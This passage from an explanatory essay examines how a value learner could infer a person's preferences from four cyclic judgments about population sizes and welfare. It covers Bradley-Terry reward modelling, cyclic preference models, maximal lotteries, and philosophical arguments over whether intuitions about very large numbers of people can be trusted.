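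According to the textbook, the formula treats people's choices as a "noisy reflection" of fixed underlying strengths. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, and compares the formula to rating players in a game, where each player's ability is fixed but luck affects every match. Applied to populations, the formula assumes that each world has a fixed value for the person and that her answers vary randomly around it.

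Because numbers are always transitive, no set of scores can agree with all four of her judgments. The score gaps that correspond to them add up to zero:

(r(2) − r(1)) + (r(3) − r(2)) + (r(4) − r(3)) + (r(1) − r(4)) = 0.

The score differences cannot all be positive, so the model must give at least one of her judgments a probability of 50% or less.

### How the number of questions decides the outcome

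Suppose she has to pick one world from each pair and always picks the same one. She picks World 2 over World 1 (addition), World 3 over World 2 (equality), World 4 over World 3 (dominance) and World 1 over World 4 (quality). These choices are slightly stronger than the original judgments, three of which were only that one world is "at least as good" as the other, but a forced choice can't express that difference.

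Let the learner ask each of the first three questions 100 times and the quality question M times. Because the first three play identical roles in the likelihood, the best fit puts the same gap g between neighbouring worlds, and World 4 ends up 3g above World 1. The logarithm of the likelihood is

300 ln σ(g) + M ln σ(−3g),

and it is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when

100 × (1 − σ(g)) = M × σ(3g).

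If M is 100, the solution is g = 0. If M is 20, substituting t = e^g gives t = 4 + 5/t³, so t is about 4.07 and g is about 1.40. If M is 500, substituting u = e^(−g) gives u³ = 4 + 5/u, so u is about 1.88 and g is about −0.63.

| Times she answers the quality question | Gap g | Prediction for each of the other three judgments | Prediction for World 1 over World 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
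| 20 | 1.40 | 80% | 1.5% | World 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | All four tied |
| 500 | −0.63 | 35% | 87% | World 1 |

With 20 quality questions, the model predicts with 98.5% probability that she would choose World 4 over World 1, although she chose World 1 all 20 times. With 500 quality questions and no change in her views, the model gets the quality judgment right but reverses the other three, giving each reversed answer a probability of about 65%.

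This result occurs because the fitted model reproduces each world's total number of wins, but not its number of wins against each opponent. In the first row, World 1 won 20 of its 120 comparisons. The model predicts that it would win 0.3 of the 20 against World 4 and 19.7 of the 100 against World 2, which also total 20.

A learner that simply picks the world with the highest score changes its choice abruptly. With 99 quality questions it picks World 4, which has a predicted 50.4% chance of being preferred to World 1, and with 101 it picks World 1. Even an important judgment can be overridden. The four judgments form a ring, so the same calculation applies if the learner asks about dominance 20 times and about each of the others 100 times. The model then predicts a 98.5% chance that World 3 is preferred to World 4, even though everyone is better off in World 4. This could easily happen, because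 a designer might not want to ask many questions about something so obvious.

The fitting has treated a steady contradiction as noise. Under the formula, answers that don't fit one ranking can only be slips, and the best fit usually places those slips where there were fewest answers. This would be sensible if she slipped at random, but under the model in the first row, the chance that she would choose World 1 twenty times in a row is about 2 in 10^37. Comparing the predictions with the answers pair by pair would reveal the problem, but this check is impossible if the learner has only one answer to each question.

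Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of the result. If the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe people's preferences correctly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. This dependence disappears in the long run if the formula is correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible replies, sampled at unequal rates, in which one pair of replies ranks higher on a direct measure of the preferences but the other pair gets the higher average score from the fitted model.

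### Asking every question equally often

Balancing the questions removes this distortion, but the results are not much better. When she answers each of the four questions 100 times, all four worlds get equal scores. Someone who was indifferent between the worlds and answered by tossing a coin would get the same scores on average, so the scores don't distinguish a person with four firm opinions from a person with none. The tie also contradicts dominance, the judgment that hardly anybody doubts.

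Four worlds make six pairs, and she has judged only four of those pairs. Suppose she also prefers World 1 to World 3, for the same reason she prefers it to World 4, and World 4 to World 2, because 199 billion people are better off in it. If she answers all six questions equally often, Worlds 1 and 4 share the highest score because each wins two of its three comparisons, and Worlds 2 and 3 share the lowest with one win each. The model then predicts a 75% chance that she will choose World 1 over World 2, which contradicts her addition judgment, and a 50% chance that she will repeat each of her equality and quality judgments.

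The ranking follows the number of wins because, with balanced questions, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options the same way as the Borda count, an old voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with five people who rank three colours. Three put blue first, but the method favours red because red does better against green. Similarly, the learner's verdict on the addition judgment depends on whether it asks about four pairs or six, even though her answer to that question is the same in both cases.

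### What the scores imply for new cases

So far the learner has one free score per world, which says nothing about a fifth world. To evaluate unfamiliar populations, it has to calculate scores from features that all populations share. Suppose it uses total welfare and average welfare:

score = a × total + b × average,

with the total measured in hundreds of billions. If it fits a and b to the data with 20 quality answers, a is about 0.87 and b about 0.003. This is nearly the total view. The largest difference in average welfare between any two of the worlds is worth about as much as 39 billion units of total welfare, which is little when the totals run to 600 billion.

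With 500 quality answers, both weights come out negative, at about −0.40 and −0.001, so the learner wrongly gives a billion people at level 50 a higher score than a billion people at level 100. A large positive weight on the average would also have placed World 1 well above World 4, but it would have made the learner very wrong about addition. Being moderately wrong about addition, equality and dominance produces a smaller total error.

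A designer would presumably forbid negative weights. With that restriction, a becomes zero and b about 0.016, so the learner ranks populations only by their average. The first learner predicts a 99.9% chance that the person prefers a trillion people at level 1 to a billion people at level 100, and this one predicts 16%. The person has never answered a question about either population. The predictions differ because the first learner's training data included her quality judgment 20 times and the second's included it 500 times.

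The designer could replace average welfare with a critical-level score, again with a threshold of 10. Both rank the four worlds in the same order, but they disagree about whether two billion people at level 60 are better than one billion at level 100. Average welfare is higher in the second population, whereas the critical-level score is higher in the first (100 billion versus 90 billion). Her four judgments provide no evidence about this comparison, so the designer's choice of features decides it.

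Eckersley adds that fixed weights on the total and the average don't produce a stable compromise. The total can grow without limit, so weights that seem reasonable for today's population could leave the average with no real influence once technology allowed a much larger population. Large reward models have the same problem, but it is harder to see because they extend a person's answers to new cases through whatever internal representation the underlying language model has learned, rather than through named features.

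### Values and errors can't be separated by behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a more sophisticated learner, one that doesn't assume mistakes are random, can never work out which answers were mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe a person using a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which represents how she gets from those values to what she does, including all her biases and mistakes. Together, the two produce her policy, which is what she would do in every situation.

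Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy in question. Paired with any reward function, this planner predicts exactly what the person does. They assume that the learner already knows the entire policy, so watching the person for longer would not help.

In the case of the four worlds, all of these accounts predict her answers perfectly:

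| What she values, on this account | What she gets wrong |
|---|---|
| More total welfare | World 1 against World 4 |
| Higher average welfare | World 1 against World 2 |
| Higher welfare for the best-off | World 2 against World 3 |
| Less total welfare | Every comparison except World 1 against World 4 |
| Giving exactly these four answers | Nothing |
| Nothing | Her answers are a habit unconnected to any values |

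Most people would dismiss the last three immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't do the same by applying a preference for simple explanations, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the same data. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any account of a person has to reproduce her policy, so it contains at least the information in the policy. The account on which she values nothing needs very little more than that, so it is among the simplest available. The account on which she values doing exactly what she does is also among the simplest, for the same reason.

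Simplicity also does not distinguish an account from its opposite. Reversing both someone's values and the way she acts on them leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program. In the table, the account on which she values less total welfare is the opposite, in this sense, of the one on which she values more.

These proofs depend on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. In an artificial language, any account could be the simplest. The proofs also concern all of a person's behaviour, because four answers contain so little information that the choice of language would decide which account was simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the account we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this by pointing out how much detail a realistic description of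 human bias needs. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a complete account would have to include the size of each effect.

### Adding assumptions about human error

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. The practical response to their theorem is to give the learner such assumptions.

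Bradley-Terry fitting assumes that mistakes are random and more common when two options are close in value. This assumption lets it produce an answer from contradictory judgments. But as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the inference fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, and at least one of the four judgments may be a mistake of this kind.

Other researchers have built particular biases into their models. Owain Evans and others modelled people who give too much weight to the near future, and inferred both a person's preferences and the strength of the bias. A learner could similarly assume that people misjudge very large numbers, which would make the quality judgment the most likely mistake. If it instead assumed that people are too impressed by improvements made one step at a time, the mistake would more likely be the addition or equality judgment. The learner could estimate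 the strength of either bias from her answers, but it could not determine from them which bias to look for.

A more flexible approach assumes at first that people are roughly rational, then lets the learner adjust its model of their mistakes as it sees more behaviour, so nobody has to list every bias in advance. It works best when the learner can also observe people in situations where their values are already known. For example, if someone is trying to win at chess, a losing move is a mistake. Nobody has a comparable set of population questions with known answers.

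The learner could also ask people which of their judgments are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the answers vary between cultures and between people, and can change with the order of the questions. People mostly agree that forgetting an appointment or misreading a label is a mistake, so shared assumptions are enough for those cases. But in the case of the four worlds, people disagree about which judgment is the mistake. Any normative assumption strong enough to settle this would have to take a side in population ethics.

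Finally, a learner might examine how a person arrives at her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may believe that she has the better hand and want to win money, or believe that her opponent has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. She would call in either case, but a program that estimated her chances from the cards would differ from one that estimated them from her opponent's confident behaviour. Looking inside the program could reveal which goal she has, if the observer correctly understands what each part represents. This is much harder to do with a human brain, but it could provide evidence that answers alone do not, such as whether someone who made the quality judgment had considered the number of people in World 4 at all.

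### Models that can represent a cycle

If giving each world a single score causes the trouble, a learner could do without those scores. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two options together and predicts which one a person will choose. It can learn all four of her judgments, because its prediction for one pair doesn't constrain its predictions for the others. How often she answered each question also matters much less. Choosing World 1 in 20 out of 20 comparisons indicates a preference close to 100%, and so does choosing it in 500 out of 500.

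Comparing every pair separately becomes slow when there are many options. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each option a short list of numbers instead of a single score. The simplest version uses two numbers, which mark a point on a flat surface. In an example with four worlds, Worlds 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit at twelve, three, six and nine o'clock on a clock face. The model compares two worlds by the angle between them, so that each world beats the one a quarter-turn counterclockwise from it and ties with the one opposite. World 2 then beats World 1, World 3 beats World 2, World 4 beats World 3, and World 1 beats World 4, so one small model reproduces all four judgments. With enough numbers per option, the method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and it includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

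To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from ratings of language-model replies. In one, replies that followed instructions well were preferred to honest ones, honest ones to helpful ones, and helpful ones to those that followed instructions well. Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The new model predicted all of them correctly. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle, so Bradley-Terry models could not have done much better. The researchers created these cycles deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in one person's judgments. On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, the new model's advantage was 7.4 percentage points with a small language model and 1.3 with a larger one.

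Other methods separate the part of someone's preferences that fits a ranking from the part that forms a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024) developed a statistical version in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. In a simple form of the calculation, suppose her preferences have strengths of 3 for addition, equality and dominance and 1 for quality. The cyclic part is the average strength around the cycle, 2.5. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero and correspond to a ranking with World 4 at the top. If all four preferences are equally strong, nothing remains. The learner can then report that her answers contain no ranking of the four worlds, which is more informative than a tie that looks like indifference.

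These models describe the contradiction accurately but don't resolve it. A learner that has to recommend one of the four worlds still needs a rule for choosing when the judgments form a cycle.

### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback, from Munos and colleagues, supplies such a rule by treating the choice as a game. Two players each pick an option, and each player's payoff is the probability that the person prefers that player's option to the other's. Players may also pick at random, with probabilities they set. The solution is a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution matches the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the match is exact only without the usual penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. *Context-dependent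 agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) credits the rule with needing only pairwise comparisons and always having a solution.

In the four-world example, a preferred world scores +1, the other scores −1, and the two unasked pairs count as ties. If p1 to p4 are the probabilities of choosing each world, the average result against World 1 is p2 − p4, since World 2 beats it and World 4 loses to it. Against Worlds 2, 3 and 4, it is p3 − p1, p4 − p2 and p1 − p3. None of these can be negative, so p1 must equal p3 and p2 must equal p4. Because of the ties, many lotteries satisfy this, including a 25% chance for each world, a coin toss between Worlds 1 and 3, a coin toss between Worlds 2 and 4, and any mixture of these. Adding the two answers suggested earlier, World 1 over World 3 and World 4 over World 2, leaves only one solution, a one-third chance each for Worlds 1, 2 and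 4.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that lotteries are better than ordinary training when preferences form a cycle. In their example, the majority preferences of three people form a cycle over three colours. Random variation in training would give one colour a slightly higher score, and the language model would favour it for no good reason. They consider an even lottery more aligned with what the group wants. Munos and colleagues show that a tiny change in the make-up of a group can switch the reward-based choice entirely to another option, while the lottery's probabilities shift only slightly.

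These arguments are mainly about groups, and they are much weaker when the conflict is within one person. When three people disagree, a lottery is fair in the sense that it gives each of them a chance of getting what they want. When one person's judgments contradict each other, at least one of those judgments, or her belief in transitivity, is mistaken, and it isn't clear why a mistaken judgment should influence the outcome. The even lottery gives a 25% chance to World 3, though she always says that World 4 is better and everyone in it is better off. Moving that 25% to World 4 would make the lottery lose on average to World 1, so the rule doesn't allow it. The two extra answers remove World 3, but a learner that didn't collect them could choose it.

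The 25% chance for World 1 comes from protecting the learner's choice against the worst possible opponent, and doesn't mean that the learner is 25% confident that World 1 is best. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether such a pessimistic aim is appropriate even for training language models. The aim is even harder to justify here, because there is no opponent to propose whichever world would beat the learner's choice.

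Randomising also makes more sense for decisions made many times than for decisions made once. A language model writes millions of replies, so if it varies them, people with different tastes will each get some they like. But a policy that determines how many people will ever live may be chosen only once, and randomising would then commit everyone to one outcome picked by chance.

The person might object to the procedure. The rule assumes that she would compare two lotteries by the chance that a world drawn from one beats a world drawn from the other. She should then regard World 1 for certain and the even lottery over all four worlds as equally good, because World 1 beats one of the four, loses to one, and ties with itself and World 3. But she might prefer World 1 for certain, or think it wrong to gamble with the future of 200 billion people, and she was never asked about lotteries.

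## Whether intuitions about vast numbers of people can be trusted

A learner can't tell from a person's answers which of them is a mistake, so it might look at how she came to give them. A debunking argument is an argument that people should distrust a particular judgment because of how it arose. Philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion have made several such arguments against the quality judgment that a billion splendid lives (World 1) are at least as good as 200 billion drab ones (World 4). The best known is number scepticism, the view that intuitions about very large numbers of people are unreliable because nobody can grasp such numbers. If this view is right, the person can drop the quality judgment, keep the other three and be consistent.

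### Bridges and billions

In *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) argues that nobody has reason to trust intuitions about tens of billions of people, "however excellent their philosophy". He compares morality to bridge building. People who laid a log across a stream could judge it by eye because they had long experience with wood. Once engineers began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete, their intuition failed and they had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to most of us. Moral intuitions, in his view, also come from limited experience, since we deal with only a few people in ordinary life. They give us a starting point, but only a theory can extend them to billions of people.

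Broome admits that moral theorists lack a check that engineers have, since a badly designed bridge falls down but a wrong moral theory causes no such obvious failure. He concludes that we need to be exceptionally careful in developing the theory, but the difference also weakens his comparison. Engineers trust their calculations over their eyes because bridges built from those calculations stay up, and no theory of population has a comparable record of success.

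The theory also has to start from some moral judgments. If someone thinks that four splendid lives are at least as good as several hundred drab ones, a theory that faithfully extends her everyday morality will extend that judgment to larger populations too. So Broome's argument is a reason not to rely on our feelings about 200 billion people, but it doesn't show which theory to rely on instead.

### Huemer's four distortions

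Huemer (2008, *In Defence of Repugnance*) lists five signs that an intuition needs revising: it conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, there is a plausible explanation of how people could have come to it by mistake, several independent arguments count against it, little else supports it, and a natural theory explains the opposite view. He treats none of these as decisive but thinks the quality judgment shows all five. To explain how people could have been mistaken, he offers four distortions, which could operate together.

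One reason to distrust these intuitions is that people imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer. Nearly everyone would choose a life at level 100 over a life at level 3, but that choice ignores how many people get to live at all. The dispute is about whether those numbers matter, so a way of judging that ignores them can't settle it. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that anyone who asks this question should include the odds, since they would probably exist in the larger world and almost certainly not in the smaller one. If the people of World 1 were picked at random from the 200 billion in World 4, each would have a 1 in 200 chance of a life at level 100 and would otherwise never exist. Tännsjö finds that the intuition tends to go away once the odds are included.

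This probably doesn't explain much about someone who holds all four judgments. Almost everyone in World 2 lives at level 1, so a person who was simply choosing where to live would also reject the addition judgment.

Our intuitions about large numbers are distorted because we can't imagine such numbers well. Imagining a billion years feels much the same as imagining a million, and most people would be only slightly more enthusiastic about a promise of a billion years of some pleasure than about a promise of a million. Huemer thinks the same happens when we imagine large populations. Our feelings about an imagined world depend heavily on its average welfare, but once its population passes a fairly low number, they hardly change with its size. This argument doesn't assume that the total view is true. We would expect our intuitions to be insensitive to the size of World 4 whether or not size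 matters morally, so their insensitivity is no evidence either way.

People also make mistakes when they add up many small amounts. In a 1978 study by Paul Slovic and others, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when they read the lifetime risk of injury in traffic than when they read the tiny risk per trip. Huemer imagines folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times. Most people guess it would end up less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. He thinks people who say no number of drab lives could be worth a million splendid ones are making an extreme version of this mistake.

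These examples are less like the quality judgment than they seem. The paper puzzle is hard because people can't follow repeated doubling, but someone comparing the worlds is given the figure of 200 billion. In the seatbelt study, people changed their answers when they saw the accumulated risk. If the quality judgment had the same source, getting the totals right should weaken it. But when Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare civilisations with equal totals, those who made no arithmetical errors still preferred the smaller, happier one.

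Huemer takes his closest parallel, about speed limits, from Alastair Norcross. If one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, it should also be worse than any amount of inconvenience, and we should lower speed limits drastically to save lives, which few people want. A defender of the quality judgment can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in return for her own convenience. The move from World 1 to World 4 offers nothing comparable to the original billion people, who lose nearly everything if they exist in World 4 at all.

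Finally, people may misjudge what a drab life is like. Even with a detailed description, it is hard to weigh the good and bad things in a life, and Huemer thinks we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Imagining a simpler life, with nothing but constant mild pleasure, doesn't help. We think of how bored we would be, or how pointless such a life seems, and react badly to something that was supposed to be slightly good. Picturing every life three levels too low would take 3% off our estimate of World 1's total welfare and wipe out World 4's.

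Tännsjö goes further and suggests that ordinary lives, with their ups and downs, may add up to about +1, so World 4 would be rather like the present. *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, a 2006 article in *Theoria*, criticises him for relying on the controversial claim that even privileged people have lives barely worth living. Huemer remarks that some people find this claim much more plausible than others do. Huemer's own point requires only that people can't reliably tell a slightly good life from a neutral or slightly bad one.

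### What the bird study measured

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Adam Cureton argued for number scepticism in talks in 2001 and 2009, drawing more on empirical evidence. Mogensen's *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022) responds to them and to Broome and Huemer. He considers four bodies of evidence and argues that none of them makes scepticism convincing: scope insensitivity in surveys, people's declining sensitivity to each further life lost or saved, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and the greater pull of single victims. Some of this evidence is much more relevant to Worlds 1 and 4 than the rest.

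The standard example of scope insensitivity is a survey by William Desvousges and others, in which people offered similar sums to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene explain such results by saying that emotions don't scale with numbers, so saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving 10. They count scope insensitivity among the tendencies that make utilitarianism harder to accept, and think it may be harder to give intuitions moral weight once we see them as part of a broader pattern of bias.

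The survey measured how much money people said they would pay, which isn't the same as how good they thought the outcome was. Someone can believe that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times better than saving 2,000 and still have the same amount of money to spare for either. Each respondent also saw only one of the three numbers. In Christopher Hsee's studies of consumer choice, people neglected quantity when they judged one serving of ice cream or one dictionary alone, but not when they saw two side by side. A reader's comment on *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a book by Raymond Kopp, Werner Pommerehne and Norbert Schwarz that lists many willingness-to-pay studies in which the effect did not appear.

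A person asked about Worlds 1 and 4 sees both numbers together, which should help but doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. Caviola and colleagues also showed people both population sizes, and the preference for more happy people over fewer still weakened as the numbers grew.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* raises a different difficulty. Studies of scope neglect vary how many individuals suffer the *same* harm. People who offer no more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000 are neglecting a plausible principle, that more victims of the same harm deserve more help. That principle doesn't settle whether many mild harms add up to a terrible one. The quality judgment likewise compares lives of very different quality, and someone could make that judgment while being fully sensitive to numbers at each level of quality.

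Declining sensitivity to further lives is more relevant. Suppose a person believes the total view, but her sense of how many people there are grows only with the square root of the number. World 4 has 200 times as many people as World 1, which feels to her like 14 times as many. She weighs 14 × 3, or 42, against 100 and mistakenly gives the quality judgment. She would switch sides if World 4 had more than about 1.1 trillion people, or 1,111 times as many as World 1, because that would feel like 33.3 times as many, and 33.3 × 3 is 100. Declining sensitivity can therefore explain why someone prefers World 1 to this particular World 4, but it can't explain the general Quality Condition, that *no* number of drab lives would be enough, unless her sense of number stops growing altogether. Huemer says something close to that, and it fits the finding that people's answers barely changed when the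 larger civilisation grew from a million people to a billion.

The other two kinds of evidence, on number perception and single victims, seem to have little bearing on the case. Psychologists distinguish a system that tracks up to four or five objects exactly from one that estimates larger collections, with errors that grow in proportion to the number. These systems help us judge a flock of birds at a glance, but nobody judges the four worlds by looking at them, and the estimating system would easily distinguish a ratio of 200 to 1 anyway. One identifiable person can move people more than a hundred anonymous ones, but everyone in both worlds is anonymous, so this effect doesn't favour either world.

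### Extrapolating from numbers people can imagine

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that nobody can imagine very large numbers but argues that intuition can still provide evidence about them. In his example, one person suffers two years of excruciating torture, while a great many others each have a mild hangnail pain for one minute. Many people believe that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. A sceptic replies that it might take the equivalent of billions of years of hangnail pain to be worse than the torture, and that because these people can't imagine that much pain, their intuition gives them no reason for their belief. Pummer asks what they would think if they could imagine it.

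A year has about 525,000 minutes, so a reader who imagines someone with a hangnail pain for a whole year is imagining 525,000 of them. She can also imagine 4 such people, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. If the torture seems worse than all of that, it should seem at least as clearly worse when the same pains fall on different people, one minute each. From here the argument has five steps:

1. If people with a perfect grasp of numbers would at some point judge the hangnails to be worse, then our confidence that the torture is worse should fall as the number of hangnails rises.
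2. Our confidence does not fall. It is as strong at 128 years as at 8.
3. So, with a perfect grasp of numbers, we would still judge the torture to be worse than any number of hangnails.
4. If we have good grounds to think that a judgment would survive under these better conditions, we have a reason to believe it.
5. So we have a reason to believe that no number of hangnails is worse than the torture.

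Some sceptics might say that their confidence does fall slightly. Pummer suspects they are instead noticing that more hangnails are worse than fewer, which is compatible with the total never becoming as bad as the torture. He claims only that people who share his reaction have a reason to believe what it suggests. This restriction doesn't matter for a value learner, because its task is to work out what one particular person should conclude from her own intuitions.

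He also considers an extrapolation in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnails, about a week's worth, might seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 might seem worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on up to two years. Pummer replies that many people do lose confidence here once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, long before the numbers become unimaginable.

The first step is the weakest. Suppose that someone with a perfect grasp of numbers would change her mind at ten million years of hangnails. Eight years is about 0.0001% of that amount and 128 years is about 0.001%, so it would be surprising if anyone's confidence changed noticeably between them. Steady confidence from 8 to 128 years is therefore weak evidence about much longer durations.

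Pummer says that most of his argument carries over to the Repugnant Conclusion, and it works better for the four worlds. On the total view, drab lives at level 3 outweigh splendid lives at level 100 once there are 34 times as many. If our confidence should fall, it should fall at numbers anyone can imagine.

### The four worlds as a village

All the proportions stay the same if we divide each population by 250 million.

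| | Who lives, and how well | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, scaled down | 4 people at level 100 | 400 |
| World 2, scaled down | 4 at 101 and 796 at 1 | 1,200 |
| World 3, scaled down | 800 at 2 | 1,600 |
| World 4, scaled down | 800 at 3 | 2,400 |

Pummer thinks most people have a fairly good grasp of numbers under 1,000. If someone still considers the 4 splendid lives at least as good as the 800 drab ones, and makes the other three judgments for the same reasons as before, she contradicts herself even though she can grasp every number involved. If she prefers the 800 here but prefers World 1 to World 4 at full size, only the scale has changed, so number scepticism is a good explanation of her quality judgment. A learner could ask her to compare the small groups, but it would have to mention that a larger human population lives elsewhere in both cases, because a group of four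 might make her think of loneliness or extinction.

Many people would probably favour the four, since Caviola and colleagues' participants preferred smaller, happier civilisations as strongly with thousands of people as with billions. In a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, Jacobsson (2019) likewise suggests that Broome would struggle to defend the total view against repugnant conclusions with smaller numbers.

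Huemer himself discusses a smaller case, about pleasures within one life, in reply to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels. They hold that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as a given period of intense pleasure, such as fifty years of ecstasy in Rachels's example. They also hold that a large gain in duration can always make up for a small loss of intensity. A series of such trades leads from ecstasy to mild pleasure, so they conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. On their view, the intuition about ecstasy and the intuitions about each trade can all be true, so the one about ecstasy doesn't need to be debunked. Someone who applied this view to the four worlds could keep all four judgments.

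Huemer answers by shortening the ecstasy to one second. A second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure, and he infers that the original intuition came from our inability to grasp how much mild pleasure would outweigh fifty years of ecstasy. But a second may be too short to contain whatever makes fifty years of ecstasy so valuable, in which case the change removes more than the difficulty of imagining long periods. The village example avoids this problem because each of the four people still has a whole splendid life.

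*Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (Gustafsson 2022) provides the different account of the error that sceptics need to explain the judgment about the village. As Jacobsson presents it, the error comes from extreme trade-offs rather than large numbers as such, so the account also covers cases with few people. Lives very close to the neutral level are extreme in this sense, since a small error about such a life can change whether it seems worth living.

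Jacobsson objects that people's judgments about these cases lean systematically in one direction, and that Gustafsson would struggle to explain this for at least one version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If people merely found lives near zero hard to judge, we would expect some to overrate them and others to underrate them. Huemer's remarks about boredom and pointlessness might explain why judgments lean one way, since people who associate drab lives with these things have a reason to picture them as worse than they are.

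### Must the conclusion seem repugnant every time?

Tännsjö recommends what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which means learning as much as possible about where an intuition comes from and relying on it only if it survives. An intuition can fail by disappearing, or by persisting but losing its value as evidence, like the impression that a stick in water is bent. To test the judgment that the splendid world is better, he proposes the principle of unrestricted instantiation, which says we should trust this abstract judgment only if it holds in every concrete version of the two worlds.

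In one of Tännsjö's versions, people in the splendid world live much as people in the drab world do, but for many hundreds of years, while in the drab world generations succeed one another. With the numbers used here, people in World 1 would live about 33 times as long as people in World 4, but World 4 would contain six times as many years of life. In another version, the splendid world consists of ten billion blue whales that feed on krill for eighty years, never hungry or worried, and each accumulates 1,000 units of happiness. The drab world has billions upon billions of ordinary people, who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed and a third quite happy, for a total of +1 each. Tännsjö doubts that the whales' world would still seem better.

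The test is stricter than logic requires. The Repugnant Conclusion covers every splendid population, so it would be false if there were even one that no drab population could surpass, as Tännsjö concedes. The Quality Condition likewise requires only one such population. Someone could give up her judgment about the whales and keep her judgment about a billion people who have everything that makes human life good.

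She would then have to explain why the whales are different. The comparisons hold everything except welfare equal, and the whales' welfare is as high as anyone could ask. If she judges two pairs of worlds differently although the levels and numbers match, she is responding to something other than welfare. Parfit came close to admitting this. He wrote that the conclusion is hard to believe partly because most of the good things in life are lost in the drab world. He found the conclusion "less repugnant" if these things survived there, with each person having one of the best experiences once and muzak and potatoes otherwise.

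*Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant*, another LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion from a variant case in which the usual intuition reverses. It suggests that people may react more to how good the best parts of a life are than to its overall quality. A learner that recorded only welfare levels and population sizes would miss this. It would infer that someone ranks drab lives below splendid ones, when she may object to the disappearance of music, love or great achievements.

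In another of Tännsjö's versions, the splendid world is a last generation that uses up all the Earth's resources, and the drab world is the continuation of life for millions of years. Many people would prefer the drab world, but that might be because they don't want life on Earth to end, which again is unrelated to how much 200 billion drab lives are worth.

### One person and a gamble

If large numbers of people cause the problem, it should disappear when there is only one person. Nebel imagines a couple who can conceive a child, Sally, in three ways. The first gives her a tiny chance of a wonderful life, but otherwise she will never exist. The second gives her the same tiny chance of an even better life, and otherwise a drab life with some discomfort. The third guarantees her a drab life without that discomfort. Nebel asks which is best *for Sally*, so the question doesn't require comparing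 populations.

The second option seems better for Sally than the first, because it improves her life if she would have existed anyway and otherwise gives her a life worth living. Nebel calls this the Probable Addition Principle. The third seems better than the second if the chance of a wonderful life is small enough, such as one in a googolplex, a number with too many digits to write out. Nebel calls this Minimal Prudence, because it would be reckless to accept near-certain discomfort on Sally's behalf for such a chance. By transitivity, a guaranteed drab life is better for Sally than a tiny chance of a wonderful one with no life otherwise.

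We can also read each of the four worlds as one person's prospects, treating the share of people at each level as that person's probability of living at that level.

| World | What the single person gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 1 in 200 chance of a life at 100, otherwise no life |
| 2 | A 1 in 200 chance of a life at 101, otherwise a life at 1 |
| 3 | A certain life at 2 |
| 4 | A certain life at 3 |

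The counterparts of addition, equality and dominance are still plausible, though some people may find a 1 in 200 chance too high to accept the step from World 2 to World 3. The counterpart of the quality judgment loses most of its appeal. Nebel thinks it is neither obviously true nor obviously false that a guaranteed drab life is better for someone than a small enough chance of a wonderful one, and he doesn't find the claim repugnant. So with one person, the argument has the same structure, but people no longer strongly believe its conclusion is false.

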